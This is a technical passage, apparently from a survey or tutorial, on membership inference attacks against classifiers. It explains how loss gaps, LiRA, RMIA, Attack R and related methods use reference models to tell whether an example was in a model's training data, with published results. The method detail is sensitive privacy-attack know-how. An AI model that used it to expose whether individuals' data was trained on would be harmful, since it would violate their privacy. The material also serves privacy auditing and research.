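Suppose the target trained on thousands of scans of children, while nearly all the attacker's scans are of adults. The target has a loss of 0.4 on the scan of a child who was not in the training set, because it learned from other children's scans. The references have an average loss of 1.6. The gap is 1.2, so the target gives the correct label about 3.3 times as much probability as the references do. With $T=1$, taking this gap at face value would raise a 50% prior that the scan was in the training set to 77%.

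References that had trained on as many children as the target would also have a loss of about 0.4, so the whole gap is bias. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack would label this child a member, along with many others who were not in the training set. Raising the threshold above 1.2 for everyone would avoid these errors but miss most of the adult members. A separate threshold for children would be better, but an attacker with enough scans to set one could have used them to train the references. Conversely, if a group is more common in the reference data than in the target's, the references have unusually low losses on it, so the gaps shrink and the attack misses more members.

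The reference models' training data can also lack a group altogether. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) consider auditors who want to know whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse material but cannot legally train reference models on such material. The researchers simulated this with harmless data by removing one class at a time from the attacker's images and then running the attack on images of that class.

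A network trained without a class gives it almost no probability, so every image in the class has a very high reference loss and looks like a member. If the reference loss is about equally high for all of them, subtracting it leaves them ranked by the target's loss alone, and the attack is equivalent to a global loss threshold. Consistent with this, LiRA with 16 shadow models did about as well as a global threshold on the missing classes, and often worse. On CIFAR-100 with its images grouped into 20 classes, it found only 1.4% of members on average at a false positive rate of 1%. RMIA often did worse than LiRA.

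These figures overstate how well the attacks would work in a real audit, because the FPR was measured on the missing class, and an auditor would have no data from that class to set a threshold. A quantile attack reached 3.8% in the same test. It learns its thresholds from the target's own scores, so it needs no reference model that can recognise the missing class. On CINIC-10 its advantage over LiRA was small.

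Milder differences in the data also matter. He et al. attacked a CIFAR-10 network using shadow and reference models trained on the part of CINIC-10 that comes from ImageNet. The ten classes and the amount of data were the same, but RAPID's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell noticeably.

### Architecture and training settings

A wrong guess about the target's architecture seems to matter less. When He and colleagues gave the attacker's models a different architecture from the target's, RAPID performed only slightly worse, except in combinations involving MobileNetV2, a compact network with an unusual layer structure. In *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024) tested four architectures on CIFAR-10. The TPR at an FPR of 1% was highest when the attacker's models matched the target, but some mismatched pairs had the best AUC. The TPR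 was also highest when the attacker used the target's optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Both attacks use the raw loss as well as the loss gap, so a score based on the loss gap alone may be more sensitive to these mismatches.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, changed several training settings at once. Their targets were ResNet-18 models trained on 25,000 CINIC-10 images for 400 passes at a learning rate of 0.1. The attacker trained 256 reference models. In the test of wrong settings, the reference models were trained for only 100 passes, with a learning rate of 0.01, twice the batch size and ten times the weight decay. In the test of mixed data, they were trained on images from a pool of 50,000, of which 20,000 came from another dataset. In a third test, each reference model was trained on 40,000 images instead of 25,000. The table gives the TPR at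 an FPR of 0.01%.

| Attack | All matched | Wrong settings | Mixed data | Wrong training set size | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-R | 4.62% | 1.62% | 3.27% | 2.42% | 0.31% |
| LiRA | 7.59% | 5.81% | 3.73% | 5.70% | 2.27% |
| RMIA | 0.24% | 0.92% | 0.28% | 0.34% | 0.15% |

Attack-R, which compares the target's loss with a percentile of the reference losses, is the closest of these attacks to the loss gap. Wrong settings alone reduced its TPR by about two-thirds, and all three mismatches together reduced it by 93%. LiRA lost most from the mixed data, probably for the same reason as in the example of the children's scans. Each reference model was trained on about 15,000 images of the original kind, while the target was trained on 25,000, so images of that kind would tend to have inflated gaps even when they were not members.

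RMIA is an exception to the pattern because it did better with the wrong settings, but it found hardly any members in any test. The individual figures are also noisy. An FPR of 0.01% allows only two or three false positives among 25,000 non-members, although each result is an average over five targets.

Golbari and colleagues use these results to argue for their own attack, which works from the target's parameters and needs no reference models. With all three mismatches present, it found 5.32% of members, more than twice as many as LiRA. But LiRA found more members at this FPR when any one of the mismatches was present alone, so imperfect reference models can still be useful.

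References trained with the target's settings still don't match it perfectly. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) trains models to imitate the target's outputs, and reports that these predict the target's confidence more accurately than ordinary shadow models do. The references should not imitate the target's low loss on its members, however, because that would leave no gap to measure.

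### References that trained on the example

The same thing happens by accident when the example gets into the reference data. Let $\ell_{\text{out}}$ be the average loss on $z$ of models that did not train on it, and $\ell_{\text{in}}$ the average loss of models that did. The uncontaminated gap for a member is $g=\ell_{\text{out}}-\ell_{\text{in}}$. If a fraction $c$ of the references trained on $z$, their average loss is

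$$(1-c)\,\ell_{\text{out}}+c\,\ell_{\text{in}}=\ell_{\text{out}}-cg$$

The target's own loss averages $\ell_{\text{in}}$ if $z$ is a member and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ if it is not. Subtracting it gives

$$\text{member: }(1-c)\,g\qquad\qquad\text{non-member: }-c\,g$$

The half-hidden truck has a loss of 3 under models that didn't train on it and 0.05 under models that did, so $g$ is 2.95. If one reference in four trained on it, the average score falls from 2.95 to 2.21 for a member and from 0 to −0.74 for a non-member. The soft minimum is more sensitive to the contaminated reference, which lowers the reference loss from 3 to 1.29 with $T=1$, compared with 2.26 for the plain average.

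For any one example, the member and non-member scores still differ by $g$, so this kind of contamination does not remove the signal. It does change how examples rank against each other, because scores fall furthest for examples with a large $g$. An attacker can use contamination deliberately by training exactly half of the references on each example. Members then score $g/2$ and non-members $-g/2$, so zero is halfway between them however difficult the example is.

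Contamination does more harm when it depends on membership. An attacker who collects data from the same sources as the target's developer will tend to pick up members more often than non-members. Let $c_m$ be the fraction of references that trained on a typical member and $c_n$ the fraction that trained on a typical non-member. For examples with the same $g$, the distance between the average scores becomes

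$$(1-c_m)\,g-(-c_n\,g)=(1-c_m+c_n)\,g$$

If all the references contain the same members as the target and lack the same non-members, then $c_m=1$ and $c_n=0$. Both groups score zero on average, and the signal disappears. Language models trained on largely the same web text can come close to this. If an evaluator instead trains the references on the test's non-members but none of its members, then $c_m=0$ and $c_n=1$. This doubles the distance to $2g$ and exaggerates the attack's success.

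An attack can work better when the reference models share training examples with the target, as long as they leave out the example being tested. He and colleagues tested RAPID with 64 such references, each sharing about half of its training data with the target. On CIFAR-10, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 10.9%, compared with 5.1% when it used four references trained on separate data. They attribute LiRA's success in a similar set-up to the models being more alike, though the larger number of references may also have helped RAPID.

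### Why difficult non-members still get high scores

Well-matched references do not prevent the errors that He and colleagues found on high-loss non-members. One of the two causes they suggest is that the reference data is only a sample of the population. The target may have trained on another photograph of the same truck when none of the references did. The target's loss on the truck is then lower than the references' loss, as it was for the children's scans, although here the references lack a single photograph rather than a whole group.

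The other cause is random variation between training runs. Suppose that the target's loss on an example varies with variance $\sigma_t^2$ and each reference's loss with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If the variations are independent, the gap from $K$ references has variance

$$\sigma_t^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{K}$$

Adding reference models reduces the variation in the average reference loss, but not in the target model's loss. Suppose a difficult non-member has losses with a standard deviation of 2 across models, and assume for simplicity that they follow a Gaussian distribution. With one reference, the reference loss exceeds the target's loss by more than 2 about 24% of the time. Even with unlimited references, the average reference loss does so 16% of the time, because the attacker has only one target model and can't average out its variation. An easy non-member, whose loss hardly varies, almost never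 has a gap that large.

Repeating the attack with new reference models reduces only the noise that comes from the references. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) combined six runs of the loss gap attack by keeping the examples that the runs consistently identified as members. At an FPR of 0.1%, this raised the TPR from 0.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.8% to 3.1% on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.2% to 0.3% on CINIC-10.

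RAPID instead uses the raw loss to recognise the errors. For example, a target loss of 3 is good evidence against membership even if the references did worse. RAPID's scoring network combines the raw loss with a loss gap from four references. For images, RAPID averages each score over eight queries on altered copies, such as flipped or shifted ones, which also reduces the noise in the target's score.

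With VGG16, using RAPID instead of the loss gap raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 2.0% to 18.8% on CIFAR-100, from 1.3% to 4.9% on CINIC-10, and from 1.2% to 2.9% on SVHN. It also raised the AUC on CINIC-10 from 0.645 to 0.799.

Reusing the raw loss accounts for only part of this improvement. In a separate test on CINIC-10 without the repeated queries and other refinements, adding the raw loss raised the AUC from 0.658 to 0.739, about half of the full gain. Adding the raw loss also helps an attack that already uses many references. When He and colleagues combined it with the score from a version of LiRA that uses 128 references, the TPR on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.2% to 4.5% and the AUC from 0.534 to 0.775. Training more references had evidently not corrected the errors on high-loss examples.

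### Learning the correction from more features

Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and call these examples "hard-to-calibrate" non-members. Their attack, LDC-MIA, also trains a small network on a shadow model's known members and non-members, but it needs only one reference model and gives the network the example's correct label as an additional feature. It also adjusts the loss gap for the number of similar examples.

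The adjustment is based on the idea that a non-member with many neighbours in the target's training set is easy to mistake for a member. The attacker cannot see that training set, so LDC-MIA counts neighbours in the attacker's own data and divides the gap by the count. Like Long and colleagues, it compares final-layer outputs, but it counts two examples as neighbours if their outputs point in even broadly the same direction (a cosine similarity above zero). Many images of the same class probably meet this very loose definition.

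The table compares the loss gap of Watson and colleagues with LDC-MIA.

| Dataset and target | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-10 | 1.0% → 2.3% | 0.707 → 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.4% → 1.6% | 0.705 → 0.752 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.9% → 4.2% | 0.741 → 0.933 |
| CINIC-10, VGG-16 | 0.4% → 1.6% | 0.768 → 0.832 |
| Adult, small network | 0.4% → 1.2% | 0.574 → 0.592 |

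LDC-MIA was better on both measures in every case. However, its balanced accuracy was lower than that of a global loss threshold on the two VGG-16 networks, for example 75.7% against 77.1% on CINIC-10.

Shi and colleagues also removed one feature at a time. Removing the loss gap hurt performance most. Removing the raw loss lowered the TPR at every FPR, while removing the label lowered it mainly at low FPRs. The evidence for counting neighbours is weaker, because they compared the adjusted gap with the plain one on CIFAR-10 at FPRs below 0.01%, which allows at most one false positive among 12,500 non-members.

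Adding reference models did not improve LDC-MIA, whose true-positive rate stayed around 9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. LiRA's true-positive rate was lower than that with 16 reference models but reached 21.3% with 256. Learned calibration, as in LDC-MIA, is therefore most attractive to someone who can train only a few models. For an attack on 25,000 images, LDC-MIA needed 39 minutes of training, while LiRA with 256 models needed 81 hours.

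### Choosing a threshold without knowing the members

Anyone who uses the loss gap to detect training data has to choose a threshold, usually without knowing any true member of the target's training set. Watson and colleagues simulated this choice, using the attacker's own data in place of members and non-members, and the most accurate threshold was often just above zero.

The default threshold is close to zero, which is about where a fair comparison should put it. Non-members have an average gap of zero and easy members have gaps only slightly larger, so an attacker who wants to maximize accuracy has to count very small gaps as signs of membership. But a gap of 0.0001 is almost no evidence. With $T=1$, it raises a prior of 50% to 50.0025%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the most accurate threshold found many members, but with a high FPR and low precision. A threshold so close to zero is also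 sensitive to bias in the reference models. If their losses were all 0.1 too high, nearly every easy example would exceed it.

To set a threshold for a low false positive rate (FPR), the attacker can train a shadow model and compute the loss gap on examples left out of its training data. The threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is the value that only one in a thousand of these gaps exceeds. With 10,000 examples, the threshold depends on the ten largest gaps, so the true FPR could easily be 0.07% or 0.13% even if the shadow model matched the target model perfectly.

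An attacker who has data that the target certainly never trained on can skip the shadow model and compute the gaps on the target itself, provided the references did not train on that data either. The resulting threshold accounts for any bias that is equal across examples, but it gives no estimate of the TPR. It works only if the known non-members resemble the examples under attack. Thaker and colleagues warn that a threshold set on public data may not give the intended FPR when that data differs from the examples under attack. The scans of children would be such a case.

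One threshold may not suit all classes even when the data matches. In a CIFAR-10 example from Shi and colleagues, a threshold of 0.001 on the adjusted gap identified aeroplanes with high precision but risked many false positives among deer and cats. Thresholds can also look good in an evaluation because they were chosen using the true membership labels. Jebreel and colleagues cite a re-evaluation in which LiRA's effectiveness collapsed when three conditions were combined: thresholds were set from shadow models, targets were trained to avoid overfitting, and members made up a realistically small share of the data.

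## Using the spread of reference losses as well as their average

Suppose two records, D and E, both have an average reference loss of 1.5 and a target loss of 1.0, so each has a loss gap of 0.5. The reference losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 on D and 0.8 on E. The target's loss is then 5 standard deviations below the average on D, but only about 0.6 below it on E. If the losses follow a Gaussian distribution, about 1 in 3.5 million models that never trained on D would have a loss this low on it, compared with more than 1 in 4 for E. The loss gap ranks the two records equally, but only the gap on D is good evidence of membership.

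### Why a ratio

To weigh a loss properly, an attacker needs to know how likely it is for a model that trained on the example and for one that did not. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, says how to combine the two. Among all tests with a given FPR, the test with the highest TPR ranks observations by their likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(\text{observation}\mid\text{member})}{p(\text{observation}\mid\text{non-member})}$$

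Each observation that the test counts as a sign of membership adds its probability under membership to the TPR and its probability under non-membership to the FPR. To get the highest TPR within a limit on the FPR, an attacker should therefore start with the observations that have the highest ratio of the first probability to the second.

Suppose that training on either record lowers its average loss from 1.5 to 1.0 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The likelihood ratio for a loss of 1.0 is then about 270,000 on record D and 1.2 on record E. The ratio for E would raise a prior of 50% to only 55%. The figure for D depends on the far tail of the Gaussian, so nobody should take it literally, but the contrast is real. (The soft minimum with $T=1$ also allows for spread, but much less, with ratios of 1.6 and 1.2.)

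Ideally, the observation would be the whole trained model. Carlini and colleagues start from that ratio, but nobody can compute the probability density of a network's parameters, so they replace the model with its loss on the example. The lemma still applies, but it guarantees only the best test among those that use just this loss. A test that also used the parameters, or the model's outputs on other inputs, could do better.

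In a citation network, a classifier labels a paper partly by its links, so including one paper in the training data also affects the predictions for its neighbours. Lassila and colleagues extended their attack BASE to use the change in the neighbours' losses as well. On the Pubmed network, with 8 shadow models, this raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0.45% to 1.16%. On two smaller networks it lowered the AUC, so the additional information does not always help in practice.

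The lemma also assumes that the attacker knows both distributions. A real attacker has to estimate them from a limited number of shadow models, which may not match the target.

### The likelihood ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, estimates the ratio as follows.

1. Train many shadow models on data like the target's, with the example in half of the training sets.
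2. Take the probability $p$ that each model gives to the correct label and convert it to log-odds, $\varphi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of $\varphi$ for the models that trained on the example ($\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}$) and for those that did not ($\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}$).
4. Query the target and compute its own $\varphi$.
5. Divide the Gaussian density at that value for the first group by the density for the second.

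Suppose that $\varphi$ averages 4 with the example and 1 without it, that both standard deviations are 1, and that the target has 3.5. The ratio is $e^3$, or about 20, which would raise a prior of 50% to 95%. When the two standard deviations are equal, the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

$$\log\Lambda=\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma^2}\left(\varphi-\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}+\mu_{\text{out}}}{2}\right)$$

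The expression in brackets is the target's distance from the midpoint between the two groups. LiRA gives this distance more weight when training on the example has a large effect and less when the results vary widely between runs.

The log-odds are needed because neither losses nor probabilities look Gaussian. On well-fitted examples, losses cluster just above zero and probabilities just below one. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 have losses of 0.010, 0.001 and 0.0001, which are hard to tell apart, but their log-odds are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. Using log-odds also removes the ceiling on the scores of easy examples. On record A, whose loss gap could never exceed 0.015, a target that gave the correct label a probability of 0.9999 would have log-odds about 5 higher than the references.

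Training new models for every example would take a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by training each shadow model on a random half of one dataset, so that each example is in half of the training sets and the same models can be used to test every example. This works only if the attacker knows in advance which examples to test.

The offline version drops this requirement. It uses only reference models, fits one Gaussian to their log-odds, and computes the probability that a non-member would score at least as high as the target did, which is 0.6% in the example above. This measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member, but not whether membership would explain it. If training on an example had no effect on its log-odds, the full ratio would be 1, yet the offline test would still treat a value 2.5 standard deviations above the average as strong evidence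 of membership.

### What LiRA found

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks using 256 shadow models, 128 of which had trained on any given image. The table gives the true-positive rate (TPR).

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10, 0.001% FPR | CIFAR-100, 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (global loss threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
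| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Watson and colleagues (loss gap) | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 11.2% |

In the city of 100,000 people with 1,000 members, the CIFAR-10 result at the stricter FPR would mean 22 correct accusations and about one false accusation. However, that FPR is hard to measure because it allows only two or three false positives in total, even over ten repetitions of the attack.

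The evaluation also favours the attacks because it sets the thresholds using the true membership labels. A later re-evaluation under more realistic conditions found LiRA far less effective. The reference models' training data also overlapped with the target's, but when Carlini and colleagues used disjoint data on CINIC-10, with 128 reference models, the attack worked just as well. It also worked on CIFAR-10 networks that someone else had trained and published. Against a public ResNet-34, using reference models of a slightly different size lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% only from about 5% to 4%.

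LiRA differs from the earlier attacks in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much the spread contributes. Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's components one at a time on CIFAR-10. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Components | Reference models only | Models trained with and without the example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example threshold on the loss | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| + log-odds | 4.7% | 1.9% |
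| + Gaussian fit | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| + several queries per image | 7.1% | 8.4% |

With reference models only, using the spread did not improve the attack once it used log-odds, probably because converting to log-odds had already removed most of the differences in spread between examples. A small change in log-odds changes the loss by about $1-p$ times as much. So if the log-odds on every example had a standard deviation of 1, the loss would have a standard deviation of about 0.01 where $p$ is 0.99 and 0.8 where $p$ is 0.2.

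The Gaussian fit helped a great deal when the attacker also had models trained on the example. But most of that gain seems to come from knowing how much training on each example changes its loss, since estimating a separate standard deviation for each example mattered little. With 1,024 shadow models, using one shared standard deviation for all members and another for all non-members lowered the TPR only from 8.4% to 7.9%. With fewer than 64 models, the shared values worked better, because a standard deviation estimated from a few models is very noisy.

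Querying the model several times helps for a different reason. Networks often train on flipped and shifted copies of each image, so the loss on these copies also helps show whether the image was in the training data. Querying both an image and its mirror image raised the TPR from 5.6% to 7.5%, and querying 18 copies raised it to 8.4%. Using all 162 possible copies brought no further improvement.

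The same two means and two standard deviations can also measure how exposed an example is, much as the AUC does for each record in the clinical datasets. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then scored each image by dividing the distance between its two means by the sum of its standard deviations. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored close to zero, correctly labelled images from CINIC-10 scored somewhat higher, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels scored highest.

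### Counting the references that did better

An attacker with enough reference models can set the threshold directly from their losses, without fitting a Gaussian. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this kind called Attack R. The attacker chooses an acceptable FPR $\alpha$ and calls the example a member if the target model's loss on it is at or below the $\alpha$-quantile of the reference losses. With 1,000 reference models and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest reference loss.

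Attack R would flag record D and reject record E, because more than a quarter of the references have a lower loss on E than the target does. The attack accounts for the spread whatever the shape of the distribution. Converting the losses to log-odds makes no difference because the conversion keeps them in the same order.

It works poorly at low FPRs. With 100 references, the lowest FPR the attacker can aim for is 1%, and every example on which the target's loss is lower than all the reference losses gets the same score. Carlini and colleagues had too few models to include Attack R in their comparison at an FPR of 0.1%. An attacker can smooth the distribution to extend it beyond the lowest observed loss, but this again requires an assumption about its shape.

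Attack R belongs to a family of tests in which the threshold is always a quantile of some set of losses:

- Attack S uses shadow models' losses on population examples with the same label.
- Attack P uses the target's own losses on population examples, which makes it a global loss threshold with a chosen FPR.
- Attack D uses the losses on the example from models trained to imitate the target. The attacker has the target label some population data and trains new models on its output probabilities.
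- Attack L uses models trained on everything in the target's training set except the example. Ye and colleagues treat it as the ideal, and Attack D as an approximation for an attacker who does not know the other training examples.

They compared four of these attacks on networks trained to classify shopping records from the Purchase dataset, using 1,000 shadow, reference or imitation models. The table gives each attack's AUC.

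| Training records | Test accuracy | Attack S | Attack P | Attack R | Attack D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 52.5% | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.840 | 0.876 |
| 5,000 | 65.4% | 0.752 | 0.755 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| 10,000 | 75.5% | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

All four attacks became weaker as the networks generalised better, but Attack R's lead over Attack P grew from 0.018, which is within the variation between runs, to 0.068, which is many times larger than that variation. Comparing each record with its own reference losses evidently matters more when overfitting is mild. Meanwhile, Attack D's lead over Attack R shrank from 0.036 to 0.013.

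### Comparing with other examples

RMIA, the robust membership inference attack of Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, takes a different approach. It tests whether the target favours the example more than it favours other examples from the population. For the example $x$ and another example $z$, the attacker computes

$$\text{LR}(x,z)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{\bar p(x)}\Big/\frac{p_\theta(z)}{\bar p(z)}$$

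where $p_\theta$ is the target's probability for the correct label and $\bar p$ is the average probability from the shadow models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, as the probability of ending up with this target after training on $x$, divided by the same probability for $z$. The score is the share of population examples for which the ratio is at least $\gamma$, a value that they set to 2 in their experiments.

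The average $\bar p(x)$ should include models trained on $x$ and models trained without it in equal numbers. An attacker with only reference models has to guess the missing half. RMIA assumes that training on an example raises its average probability from $p_{\text{out}}$ to $a\,p_{\text{out}}+(1-a)$, which gives

$$\bar p(x)=\tfrac12\big[(1+a)\,p_{\text{out}}+(1-a)\big]$$

The attacker chooses $a$ by attacking one shadow model with another and keeping the value that works best, which was 0.3 for CIFAR-10.

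This correction makes a low probability from the target count against membership even when the references did worse, much as RAPID does by adding the raw loss. Suppose the target gives a difficult non-member a probability of 0.05 and the references average 0.005. The uncorrected ratio is 10, higher than the 4.7 of record B, for which the target's probability was 0.70 and the references' average was 0.15. With $a=0.3$, the ratios become 0.14 and 1.56, so record B ranks far above the non-member. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the correction lowered the AUC by up to 5.5 points.

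Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of models. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Models | Attack R | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reference | 0.637, 0.07% | 0.532, 0.48% | 0.686, 1.19% |
| 4 references | 0.635, 0.65% | 0.546, 0.97% | 0.710, 2.91% |
| 127 references | 0.644, 1.52% | 0.552, 1.37% | 0.717, 4.18% |
| 127 references and 127 models trained on the example | not applicable | 0.720, 3.39% | 0.723, 4.31% |

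RMIA is clearly the strongest of the three when the attacker has only reference models. Part of its lead over Attack R comes from making 18 queries per image instead of one, but it still had a TPR of 2.42% with a single query and 127 references. When the attacker also has models trained on the example, LiRA and RMIA are nearly equal, and the difference in TPR is about as large as the variation between targets.

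Researchers disagree about how weak offline LiRA is. Carlini and colleagues reported that it had an AUC of 0.674 on CIFAR-10 and a TPR at most 20% lower than the full attack with the same number of models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.552 with the published code. They note that two earlier papers, one of them also from Shokri's group, show the same discrepancy.

### How the scores relate

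Lassila and colleagues prove that RMIA and BASE can rank all examples in the same order. This suggests that RMIA's comparison with the population adds no new information, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues credit it with much of the attack's strength. For a given target, the population examples have the same ratios $p_\theta(z)/\bar p(z)$ whichever example is under attack. With $\gamma=1$, RMIA's score is therefore the position of $p_\theta(x)/\bar p(x)$ in a fixed list, and ranking examples by position is the same as ranking them by the ratio itself. BASE also ranks by this ratio, since the soft minimum at $T=1$ is minus the logarithm of the average probability.

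The argument almost holds for other values of $\gamma$, which can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two examples. This would explain why Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that the choice of $\gamma$ hardly matters. It would also explain why RMIA needs many population examples. With 25, the score can take only 26 values, so many examples tie. RMIA's AUC was 0.587 with 25 population examples, 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000. Its lead over offline LiRA probably comes from the correction for missing models and from relying on an average, which takes few models to estimate.

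The population could still help the attacker choose a threshold. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that, with $\gamma=1$, flagging scores above 0.99 gives an FPR of about 1%. Lassila and colleagues found that this rule generally fails, with an actual FPR of 0.1–0.2% on CIFAR-10. The papers may disagree because they used different comparison examples. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared each image with the target's non-members, which nearly guarantees an FPR of about 1%, but a real attacker does not know which images are non-members. If the comparison set also contains members, a non-member has to outrank them too, so fewer non-members score above 0.99.

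Neither BASE nor RMIA uses the standard deviation of an example's reference losses. On two citation networks, leaving it out helped when there were few shadow models and hurt when there were many. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Each example was in the training data of half of the shadow models.

| Network and number of shadow models | BASE | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, 8 | 3.8% | 1.2% |
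| Cora, 128 | 6.8% | 20.3% |
| Citeseer, 8 | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Citeseer, 128 | 7.2% | 27.9% |

BASE estimates only one average per example, so additional models soon stop helping. LiRA estimates two means and two standard deviations, which takes more models but can capture more information. Its gains were much smaller on some other networks. Lassila and colleagues attribute this to how closely the log-odds follow a Gaussian distribution, and they doubt that it would be practical to train so many models for a large real dataset.

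### When the plain average is good enough

If offline LiRA uses the same standard deviation for every example, it ranks them by the target's log-odds minus the references' average log-odds. This is the plain difference from the reference average, measured in log-odds instead of loss. On CIFAR-10 it found as many members as the version with individual standard deviations. A plain average is therefore often good enough for an attacker who has only reference models, provided it is an average of log-odds or probabilities. Averaging raw losses lost most of the achievable TPR in the same experiment. An attacker with one reference model has to use the plain difference, because a spread can't be estimated from a single loss.

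The raw loss gap also came close to LiRA on a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. At an FPR of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues measured a TPR of 1.1% for the raw loss gap and 1.4% for LiRA. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA's relative lead was larger, with a TPR of 0.09% against 0.02%.

We still need the spread of the reference losses to make a claim about one particular person, because the false positive rate for someone like the person in record E can be far above the average rate.

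## Getting a reference loss with few or no extra models

Each reference model requires another training run. In *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), training one reference model on a graphics processor (GPU) took about 25 minutes for CIFAR-10 and nearly 10 hours for ImageNet. At that rate, training 256 ImageNet reference models would occupy a single GPU for more than 100 days. Most attackers couldn't afford to train even one reference model for the largest commercial models.

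### What more references buy

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Watson and colleagues, using ten references instead of one raised AUC by up to 0.05 and accuracy by up to 0.03. These gains are limited because averaging reduces the references' variation slowly and leaves the target's own variation unchanged. If the losses of independently trained references on an example have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so ten references reduce it to about a third and a hundred reduce it to a tenth. If the target's loss varies as much as a single reference's, the standard deviation of a non-member's gap falls only from $1.41\sigma$ with one reference to $1.05\sigma$ with ten, and it never falls below $\sigma$.

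The effect is larger in the tail, where false accusations come from. With Gaussian losses, the gap on a non-member exceeds $3\sigma$ by chance 1.7% of the time with one reference, 0.21% with ten and 0.13% with unlimited references. So extra references help an attacker who needs a low FPR much more than the AUC suggests. Zarifzadeh and colleagues' results for RMIA, which compares the target's probability with the references' average, fit this pattern.

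| References | CIFAR-100, AUC | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.01% FPR | CINIC-10, AUC | CINIC-10, TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.872 | 2.1% | 0.790 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.889 | 4.9% | 0.806 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.898 | 7.1% | 0.815 | 3.2% |
| 127 | 0.906 | 11.5% | 0.823 | 5.1% |

Four references achieve most of the possible AUC, but only about 60% of the TPR that 127 references reach.

### Making a copy of the target forget

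An attacker who has the target's weights doesn't need to train a reference model from scratch. Watson and colleagues made one by copying the target and continuing to train the copy on the attacker's own data. Networks that train on new examples tend to lose some of what they learned from old ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. A non-member should have a loss gap close to zero, since the copy had nothing to forget about it. Earlier research found that networks most readily forget examples with unusual features, which are also likely to have large loss gaps.

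The weakness is that the copy may not forget enough. Training on the half-hidden truck lowered its loss from 3 to 0.05. If the extra training undoes only half of that drop, the loss gap is about 1.5 instead of 2.95. Using several copies reduces random error, but they all start from the same target, so they may retain the same traces of its training data. Watson and colleagues measured their gain of 0.05 with references of this kind, so the gain may differ for references trained from scratch.

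On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.676 for the raw loss, 0.708 with forgetting and 0.731 with a reference trained from scratch, so forgetting gave a little over half of the improvement that the trained reference gave. The share was about four-fifths on the CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation, half on German Credit and a third on Adult. These shares are rough because the results varied between runs. Forgetting usually needed fewer passes through the data than training from scratch, but Watson and colleagues had to tune the learning rate and batch size to keep the copy about as accurate as the target.

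### Predicting the normal score from the example

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reference models with a model that predicts what score is normal for an example.

1. Collect examples that the target did not train on.
2. Query the target on each and record its confidence in the correct label, on a scale close to log-odds.
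3. Train a second model to predict, from the image alone, the score that only a share $\alpha$ of similar non-members would exceed.
4. Call a new example a member if the target's score on it is at or above the prediction.

The second model learns to predict this quantile by minimising the pinball loss. For a predicted threshold $q$ and an actual score $s$, this is

$$\max\{\alpha(q-s),\ (1-\alpha)(s-q)\}$$

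With $\alpha=1\%$, the loss penalises a prediction that is too low 99 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the 99th percentile. For example, an image of an airliner against a clear sky gets a high threshold, while one of a half-hidden truck gets a low threshold. Bertran and colleagues prove that the attack's average FPR is $\alpha$ if the model minimises the expected pinball loss and comes from a flexible enough set of models.

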